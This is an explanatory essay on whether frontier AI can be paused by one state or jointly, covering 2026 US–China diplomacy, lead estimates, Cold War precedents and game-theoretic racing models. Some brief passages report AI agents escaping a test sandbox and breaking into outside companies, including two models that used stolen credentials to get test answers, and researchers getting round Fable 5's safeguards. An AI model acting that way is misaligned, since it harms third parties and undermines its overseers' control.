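# Pausing frontier AI alone or together, and the danger of forcing other states to comply

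## What AI restraint means and where governments stand

Capability restraint means deliberately slowing, capping or halting the growth of frontier AI. Frontier AI includes the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work that produces the next ones. A halt is called a pause, and a slowdown is called pacing. Some advocates want only the ability to slow down later, if things start to look bad. Others want an indefinite stop before anyone builds superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both goals are difficult to achieve because several companies in at least two countries can train frontier systems, and one country's decision to stop does not bind the others.

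Suppose the United States halts all frontier training on 1 January, China does not, and Chinese developers are six months behind (a figure for illustration only). The best AI in the world stops improving until the end of June, when Chinese systems take the lead and the frontier starts advancing again. The US government can restart training, offer China something in return for stopping, or try to make China stop. If China halts instead and the United States carries on, the frontier keeps advancing without a break. China would face the same choices from further behind, with the gap growing.

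Either halt would be unilateral restraint, meaning that one state or coalition holds back while other capable states continue. Restraint is multilateral when every state able to reach the frontier holds back, each on condition that the others comply. A holdout is a state that refuses to join such an agreement, or joins and breaks it. Coercive enforcement means using threats or harm to make a holdout comply. It ranges from cutting off trade to sabotage and military attack. People in the United States have already discussed strikes on Chinese data centres.

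It also matters who pauses. A company can stop by itself, but its competitors are free to carry on, as they were when OpenAI paused its model training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

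A state can stop every company on its territory from training or releasing models. No government has ordered a halt to training, but the US government came fairly close to halting releases. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes two months of improvised federal restrictions on new models. Export controls made two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unavailable for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. So the US government can act quickly against its own companies when it wants to. Those restrictions limited access to finished models, but a pause in the sense used here would have to cover the training of new ones.

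A coalition pause covers more ground, since companies could not escape it by moving to an allied country. If China stayed out, the pause would still be unilateral restraint, and the January example would apply with few changes. Only a worldwide pause would keep every state from carrying on, but each state would then need a way to know that the others had stopped. Very few governments would need to agree at present, because very few countries can reach the frontier, but that may change. Axios notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with the leaders and putting advanced capabilities beyond any one government's control.

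### Why some people want restraint and others refuse it

Most calls for a pause are driven by a fear of losing control of AI, which combines concerns about recursive self-improvement and misalignment. In recursive self-improvement, AI takes over designing its own successors, so each generation might build the next one faster than people could. A misaligned system pursues something other than what its developers intended. Nolan quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who thinks it "insane" to hand over control of recursive self-improvement to a system that isn't clearly aligned.

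In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. The models found an unknown vulnerability, got onto the open internet and used stolen credentials. The incident is good evidence that capable agents will break through barriers for a trivial goal, but weaker evidence that people could not stop them. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

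A second fear is misuse. In April Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, an ability with obvious uses for criminals and terrorists. Others worry about the military balance, because a state that expects a rival to pull far ahead may act rashly before that happens. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, has compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

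These fears do not all call for a pause. Guarding models against theft and limiting who may use them would deal with much of the misuse problem at any speed of development. The military worry is largely about relative position, so it might ease if two rivals advanced quickly at the same pace. Loss of control is different because a system that nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it. These distinctions help explain the diplomacy of 2026, since a government can sincerely support AI safety, meaning keeping models away from terrorists, and have no interest in slowing down.

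Some opponents of restraint argue that a pause would delay new medicines and slow economic growth. It would also hit savings directly in the United States, where roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. That would make a halt painful and might deter politicians, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the technology is. Other opponents doubt the danger, which President Donald Trump has likened to climate change and other things he calls hoaxes. Many American officials and executives take the danger seriously but still think that slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

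### The diplomacy and the calls for a slowdown, May to December 2026

The US–China talks first focused on the misuse of AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) recounts that after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent doubted the talks would be happening if China were ahead, and he wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and then extend them to the rest of the world.

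Pressure to slow down came from inside the companies. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. On 28 July staff of the leading US companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and by the next day more than 1,200 had signed it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

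The statement's signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one. They said they were going to the government because competitive pressure was too intense for any single company to slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all held back, yet each loses by holding back alone.

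On 14 September the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), in which its experts assessed new commitments from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Some US lawmakers agreed that AI development was moving too fast. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used his last address to the General Assembly to ask for guardrails. These statements came in the weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington, amid hopes of a breakthrough on AI.

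It did not come, although negotiators had raised AI at trade consultations the weekend before. Bessent spoke of a hotline and of reaching a common view on major risks such as out-of-control AI agents, according to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). According to the Chinese account described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump at the summit that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump said afterwards that they "didn't spend that much time talking about it".

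Late on Friday 25 September, the White House announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and to set up a channel through which each government could alert the other to incidents. Despite its name, the dialogue is about AI in general, not systems that far exceed humans, because Trump had decided that week to rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' texts. China's uses "AI" throughout. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council promised it "in November 2026".

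Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Analysts who spoke to CBS News for *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw some value in the summit's working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. That seems fair, since a channel for warnings could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after a model escapes or an attack goes wrong, although it places no limit on what either country may build.

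The White House quickly ruled out anything more. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On Saturday 26 September, the day after the announcement, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He explained that the country was leading China "by a lot" and that a leader does not open up its technology to a rival (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, Al Jazeera, 2026). In May, Bessent had treated that lead as the reason talks were possible.

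On 2 October, The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) that Trump had announced a voluntary accord to address concerns about AI, signed by the leaders of six major US technology companies. He again rejected calls to work with China on safety. The accord leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place because signatories can leave and Chinese developers never joined.

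Chinese officials wanted more from the dialogue, though not a halt. A Chinese source close to the negotiations told 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. The commentary, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed possible topics: a shared scale for grading AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control; rules on which incidents to report, how fast, and what happens if a government fails to report; and a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice. The second would go well beyond the September text because it includes consequences for non-compliance. But a state could meet all of these demands and keep training at full speed. China's government had described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for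 advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

China moved towards regulation at home. On 3 November its economic planning agency announced faster work on AI legislation, along with safety standards covering AI systems from development to retirement, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, carried an essay on global AI governance. Its author saw signs that frontier models were already escaping human constraints, and thought an intelligence explosion might endanger humanity's survival. Because it appeared in *Qiushi*, the essay suggests that some in the party are listening to fears of losing control of AI. That would make a joint halt easier to imagine, though the essay does not amount to a Chinese offer to join one.

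Bessent set out the American aims again on 10 November, before the presidents' third meeting of the year. He wanted to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command, and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

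Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Trump then told NBC that they had discussed SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*, 2026). He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation meant to control SI and would not allow it. The White House also promoted a live Fox News interview from Shenzhen, listing super intelligence among its subjects (*ICYMI*, 2026). Xi called on the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

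It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next session as scheduled for that month. By early December, no public account of a separate session had surfaced, and neither government had announced a result beyond the presidents' remarks. Abiri thought the September deal was a good first step, but an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the two governments to next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

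No state has agreed to a pause, alone or with others. The United States has explicitly refused one. China has asked for human control, common standards and prompt warnings, but has not offered to stop its own developers. Company leaders have gone further than either government, but they cannot commit a state. OpenAI's leadership proposed limits on capability on 30 November, and Anthropic replied within the week. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

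## What happens when one state pauses and others continue

When the leading state pauses alone, it delays the world frontier at least until the next state catches up and takes the lead. Most estimates of the delay therefore start from the size of the lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think a US pause "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company draws level. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt. They expect that the next-closest developer would catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China paused together but left everyone else free to continue.

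Nobody knows how far away superintelligence is. If it is ten years away, a six-month pause hardly matters. If it is one year away, six months is a lot of extra time to prepare, but a follower that keeps going may reach superintelligence first.

### How far behind China is

Six months is close to the historical average gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

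On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which beat some American flagship models on popular rankings. This probably shrank the lead of six to 12 months that American policymakers had counted on, though Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead might have collapsed. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the US frontier on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On Epoch's broader index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

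The difference was also large in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which British and American government testers had models attack a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

Some reports give the performance gap between US and Chinese AI models as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts it at 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%. A 3% difference in performance might take a few weeks or a year to close, so these figures are a poor guide to how long the leading state could pause before the other caught up.

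In September, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in an interview with Chan and Castillo (2026) for *As the world debates the risks of AI*. But by 27 November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, was warning that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Six months is a fair round estimate of the gap, though four or nine would also be defensible.

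Most of these figures measure how long ago the best American models were as capable as the best Chinese model is now. Estimating the effect of a pause requires knowing how long the follower will take to reach the point where the leader stopped. scaling01 also forecast this, with Claude Mythos Preview as the target. Anthropic released that model to selected partners in April. The two fastest-improving Chinese companies looked likely to match it around the end of December, eight to nine months after its release. The trend for Chinese models as a whole pointed to March 2027.

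Those forecasts assume that American companies keep going and Chinese companies keep learning from them. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that people planning a slowdown should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed. Chinese developers have their own chips, talent and data. They also benefit from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from US suppliers, espionage, staff returning from American companies, and American models that speed up their research. Nobody has a good estimate of how much these sources contribute. scaling01 says only that distillation accounts for some of China's recent gains.

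### A worked example

If the leader stops when it is six months ahead, the follower can keep up its usual speed by copying the leader's work until it catches up six months later. After that, it has nobody to copy and slows down. If copying had supplied 40% of its speed, it advances at 60% of its old pace and makes 10.8 months' worth of progress over the next 18 months (0.6 × 18).

Two years after the pause began, the world frontier is therefore where it would have been after 10.8 months without a pause. It is 13.2 months behind the path it was on before the pause, and the pausing state is 10.8 months behind the follower. These inputs are only illustrative, especially the 40%.

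More generally, let the lead be *g* months, let the follower's speed after catching up be a fraction *s* of the old pace, and let the pause have lasted *T* months, where *T* is longer than *g*. Then:

- pausing state's deficit = *s* × (*T* − *g*)
- delay to the world frontier = *T* − *s* × (*T* − *g*)

The pausing state's deficit and the delay to the frontier always add up to *T*, the length of the pause. Until the follower catches up, each month of the pause delays the frontier by a full month. After that, each month partly delays the frontier further and partly adds to the pausing state's deficit.

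The table shows the position after 24 months. Each cell gives the delay to the world frontier, then the pausing state's deficit, in months.

| Lead at the start | Follower keeps 100% of its speed | Keeps 80% | Keeps 60% | Keeps 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0 / 21.0 | 7.2 / 16.8 | 11.4 / 12.6 | 15.6 / 8.4 |
| 6 months | 6.0 / 18.0 | 9.6 / 14.4 | 13.2 / 10.8 | 16.8 / 7.2 |
| 9 months | 9.0 / 15.0 | 12.0 / 12.0 | 15.0 / 9.0 | 18.0 / 6.0 |

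MIRI's six-month estimate matches the case in which the follower loses no speed. If the follower moves at 60% speed, three more months of lead would add only 1.8 months of delay. With a six-month lead, cutting the follower's speed from 80% to 60% would add 3.6 months. So for a long pause, China's dependence on American work probably matters more than the exact size of the lead, even though the lead gets most of the attention. Short pauses are different because a leader that is six months ahead and stops for three months delays the frontier by three months and is still ahead when it restarts.

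A deficit of 10.8 months would be serious. scaling01 notes that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the follower's best systems could complete tasks about six and a half times as long as the pausing state's best systems could.

This calculation leaves out several things that could change the result a great deal. A pausing United States could still withhold advanced chips from China, which would slow the follower further, but its idle data centres might also be rented to foreign developers. Researchers who wanted to stay at the frontier could move abroad and take their knowledge with them. Theft could also wipe out the lead on the first day. That would set *g* to zero and, with the follower at 60% speed, cut the delay after two years to 9.6 months and raise the deficit to 14.4 months.

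Open-weight models would reduce the pausing state's disadvantage. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best of them have lagged the closed frontier by four months on average, and the Chinese company Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights. If the United States paused and Chinese companies kept releasing weights, Americans could run models not far behind China's best, but only for as long as China allowed the releases.

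If AI took over more of the research, Chinese developers could also advance faster after catching up than the old frontier ever did. If they advanced a third faster, they would erase the whole delay by month 24.

### The case for pausing alone

Few people want one state to pause alone. In Astral Codex Ten's mock dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the opponent keeps attacking a lone pause, and the supporter keeps explaining that "almost nobody" wants one. The supporter quotes the activist group PauseAI, which primarily wants an international treaty that China would also sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, and David Krueger also want the United States to stop only if others do.

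But PauseAI has also said that individual countries can and should pause right away. The head of its American branch, speaking personally, has defended this by arguing that competitors would have no American frontier research to imitate and would need longer to work things out themselves. This is the 40% in the example. Critics accept that a US pause would slow China somewhat, but they expect China to close the gap anyway. They also think most of the slowdown would come early, before the systems were dangerous enough for it to matter much.

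PauseAI's campaigners also argue on moral grounds that a state should not advance dangerous capabilities, whatever anyone else does. This argument has some force, since "they would have done it anyway" is usually a poor excuse. But governments also have a duty to protect people. If a rival builds the same system a year later with fewer precautions, the pausing state has avoided blame, but its citizens are safer only to the extent that they made good use of the year.

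The more hopeful argument is that China might respond to an American halt by slowing down too, or by using its new lead to take more care. China may be racing largely because it fears the United States, in which case the halt would remove much of its reason to hurry. Likewise, if China stopped tomorrow and Americans could confirm it, many people in Washington would feel safer, and some would argue for slowing down.

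If one state paused, others would see a chance to pull further ahead. Trump has already cited the American lead as a reason not to slow down, which suggests that a Chinese pause would not persuade him. Chinese leaders would probably respond the same way if China led and the United States paused, though they have shown more interest in controls.

### The case against, and some replies

Nora Belrose predicts in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would push AI research into countries with looser rules. Companies could relocate, and the least careful developers would take the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a similar problem among companies, where those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause.

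A national law would also bind careless companies at home, so the remaining worry is about careless foreign ones. Tests of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI provide some evidence for this worry, because the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks. That shows a weakness against misuse but is weaker evidence about loss of control, and the AI agents that escaped their test environment in the summer of 2026 were American.

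Pausing early also uses up a lead that could be more valuable later. A careful state with a six-month lead could stop for three months just before a dangerous step, test its systems and still be ahead. After pausing alone for two years, it could no longer do this, and the close race that followed would leave both sides less time for safety work. This is probably the best argument against a lone pause now. But it depends on the leading state recognising the dangerous step in time and being willing to stop there. The current US government says it will not slow down while it is ahead, so it may never use its lead for safety.

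Belrose also feared that a pause would harm alignment research, the work of making AI pursue what its developers intend. She expected the field to enter a "winter" in which plausible but false ideas became orthodoxy because researchers had no new evidence to test them against. A pause in 2023 would have left them studying GPT-4. The objection is weaker now, because the models of 2026 are far more capable and have misbehaved in ways that give researchers plenty to study. But researchers in the pausing state still could not study failures that appear only in stronger systems. The people building those systems would be in another country and would have little reason to take advice from a state that had stopped building its own.

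Another objection is that hardware could build up during a pause, since a ban on training would not necessarily stop companies from buying chips. If the largest affordable training run doubles in size every six months (again, only for illustration), the first run after a two-year pause could be 16 times the size of the last one before it. *Pause For Thought* argues that gradual progress lets people find and fix faults in weaker systems, and that a pause may replace it with a sudden jump.

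A government could also limit the jump in capabilities after a pause by capping chip purchases or by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. If only one state paused, the follower would have kept using its chips, so the end of the pause would not cause a sudden jump at the world frontier. The jump would come from the pausing state trying to catch up. Its stockpiled chips would help it recover the lead, but a government that had fallen almost a year behind would be strongly tempted to use them all at once.

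In the comments on Belrose's essay, one critic defended a national pause as a stop-gap that would make room for stronger international regulation. Belrose replied that nobody can assume a temporary pause will lead to a global one, and asked whether a pause that didn't would be worse than none. In the example, a stop-gap that fails after two years gives the world 13.2 more months but leaves the United States 10.8 months behind, with less to offer China in the next negotiation. Someone who thinks any superintelligence would be fatal may still want the extra time, but someone who mainly fears Chinese dominance would not.

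### Two Cold War precedents

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States would destroy its stockpile and keep only defensive research, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped that demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

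The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and the treaty had no inspections that might have changed their minds.

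Nixon's decision still looks sensible, mostly because the United States gave up so little. It had nuclear weapons and saw limited military use for biological ones, so Soviet cheating did not shift the balance of power. A government that expects AI to decide economic and military strength would be giving up much more. But American officials also worried that their research was showing poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. That worry was a good reason to stop even if the Soviet Union carried on, and it resembles PauseAI's point about giving competitors less to imitate.

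The nuclear test moratorium also began with one state acting alone. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop and called on others to follow. The United States and Britain went ahead with their own tests, and in August offered to suspend them for a year from 31 October. The Soviet Union resumed testing in the meantime and set off its last two explosions before the moratorium in early November. After that none of the three tested for almost three years. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

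The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and tested two days later. More than 50 explosions followed before the end of the year, including the largest in history. Soviet scientists must have been preparing while diplomats were still negotiating a permanent ban. The United States responded with underground tests within weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. This resembles the stored-up hardware problem, since weapons designers had kept working and had a backlog of designs to try. AI researchers could likewise spend a pause preparing training runs.

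Diplomacy continued after the collapse. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests, and in August the three governments signed a treaty banning all except underground tests. So a state that pauses first can sometimes persuade others to follow, and even a temporary halt may be worthwhile. In both cases, though, the United States kept a large nuclear arsenal while it waited to see what the Soviet Union would do. A state that stopped frontier training would have only its existing models, its chips and the option of restarting.

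### The US order of June 2026

A US government order briefly took the country's most capable models out of use in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government told the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

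Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check.

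The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security problems, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use.

The order restricted finished models but not training. It also lasted less than three weeks, too short to show whether Chinese developers would slow down without American models to copy.

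The government got a leading model off the market within hours, but that may achieve little if similar models remain available elsewhere. If Anthropic's tests were right, withdrawing Fable 5 took a useful product away from its users while attackers could still use Kimi K2.7 to do what had worried the government. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. But the order could not have stopped releases in China, where Moonshot announced Kimi K3 fifteen days after Fable 5 came back.

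## What makes a joint pause hold or fail

A joint pause holds if each state expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. That expectation depends largely on how dangerous each government thinks frontier AI is, since a state that causes a catastrophe by racing suffers it too.

### How beliefs about danger change the game

Suppose two states each choose whether to pause or race, with these illustrative payoffs. If both pause, each gets 60. If only one races and nothing goes wrong, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both race safely, they get 50 each. A catastrophe leaves both with −100, whoever caused it. Let *c1* be the risk of catastrophe when one state races and *c2* the risk when both do. The expected payoffs are:

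- racing alone: 100 × (1 − *c1*) − 100 × *c1* = 100 − 200 × *c1*
- pausing while the other state races: −100 × *c1*
- racing when both race: 50 × (1 − *c2*) − 100 × *c2* = 50 − 150 × *c2*

| Risk if one races / both race | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 60 | 80 | −10 | 20 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 25% / 35% | 60 | 50 | −25 | −2.5 | Do what the other does |
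| 25% / 55% | 60 | 50 | −25 | −32.5 | Pause, whatever the other does |

With risks of 10% and 20%, both states race and get 20 each, when they could have had 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma.

At 25% and 35%, a state does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but any of them can catch a hare alone. Neither state wants to cheat a partner that is pausing, so an agreement mainly has to reassure each that the other will pause. A state that puts the chance of the other pausing at *p* expects a payoff of 60*p* − 25(1 − *p*) from pausing and 50*p* − 2.5(1 − *p*) from racing, so it pauses only if *p* is above about 69%.

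When *c1* is 25% and *c2* is 55%, a second racer adds so much danger that a state would rather fall behind than join in. If *c1* is low and *c2* high, say 10% and 45%, the game becomes chicken. Each state then wants to race only if the other doesn't, and each has a reason to commit to racing before the other does.

Advocates of racing usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out their view as a payoff matrix and disputes the payoffs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at human level across all cognitive tasks.) The paper argues that racing increases several risks, that the prize may be smaller than advocates expect, and that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium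 on superintelligence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, if the winner's advantage is large enough, the players race however bad the shared catastrophe would be. The payoff example shows one way this can happen. If a second racer adds no danger, so that *c1* and *c2* are equal, a state whose rival is racing runs the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it joins in. Its choice then depends only on its payoff if no catastrophe occurs, which is 50 if it races and 0 if it pauses. A worse catastrophe would not change that choice unless the rival also stopped.

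The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If the United States estimates it at 25% and 35% while China estimates it at 10% and 20%, China races whatever the United States does, and the United States, expecting this, races too. So convincing one government of the danger isn't enough, unless it becomes worried enough to pause alone. Shared testing and incident reports might bring the two estimates closer together, though they don't limit what either government can do.

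### More racers, and racers who know more

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between any number of teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could work without precautions. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates this set-up.

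Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, its score (capability minus safety level) would be 0.2, and the rival could win with any safety level below 0.3, such as 0.29. The rival would do so, because a 29% chance of a safe victory is better than a certain loss. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.3, the gap between the two teams' capabilities. The rival could then tie only by taking no precautions, and the risk of disaster is 70%. With a bigger lead, or a rival that minded losing less, the leader could be more cautious.

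Adding teams makes this worse because the best two are usually closer in capability. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). The average disaster risk is then 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information increases the danger. If none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each does best with a safety level of 1/*n*, and the risk with two teams falls from 67% to 50%. The difference is larger when capabilities range up to 4, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Two uninformed teams then take every precaution, while two well-informed teams still run a 23% risk on average because they sometimes discover that the race is close.

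These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are useless as forecasts, and no one in the model has the option of stopping. But it suggests that closing some programmes would help even if the others kept racing, and that publishing capabilities before agreeing on limits could backfire. In a joint pause, each side needs to know whether the other is keeping its promise, rather than how capable the other is. In practice, it is hard to show compliance without also revealing capabilities.

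### Stopping on conditions

A joint pause can hold even in a prisoner's dilemma if each state pauses only while the other does. At risks of 10% and 20%, a state that secretly races while the other pauses expects a payoff of 80. If the other state finds out and resumes, the cheater's payoff falls to 20, below the 60 it gets when both pause. Cheating therefore has a lower expected payoff than pausing when the chance of detection is above one third, provided detection comes before the cheater has won the race.

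Anthropic moved towards conditional restraint when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original policy, which committed the company to pause development by itself if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic's main argument for the change was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that slowing down alone would leave it behind.

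In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* set out what a credible pause would require. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The parties would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or temporarily pause if the others verifiably did so. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai took this to mean that both the United States and China would have to take part.

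A call for a six-month pause in 2023 met none of these conditions. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but, as Lawfare explains, no company paused because none could be confident that the others would follow. A commentary from the National University of Singapore criticizes Anthropic for listing what a pause would need (a trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to judge whether each had been met) without proposing any of them. It asks how much alignment research would have to achieve before development could resume, and who would check. The criticism is fair, because a state that stops without knowing when it can restart has little reason to trust whoever decides.

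Scher and colleagues would start the halt as soon as governments agree, without waiting for a warning sign, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. The halt might last decades. It could end when alignment research had succeeded for several years, experts agreed that its methods worked, strong controls on misuse were in place, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. This membership reflects where power lies, but if the two disagreed, there would be no other member to break the tie.

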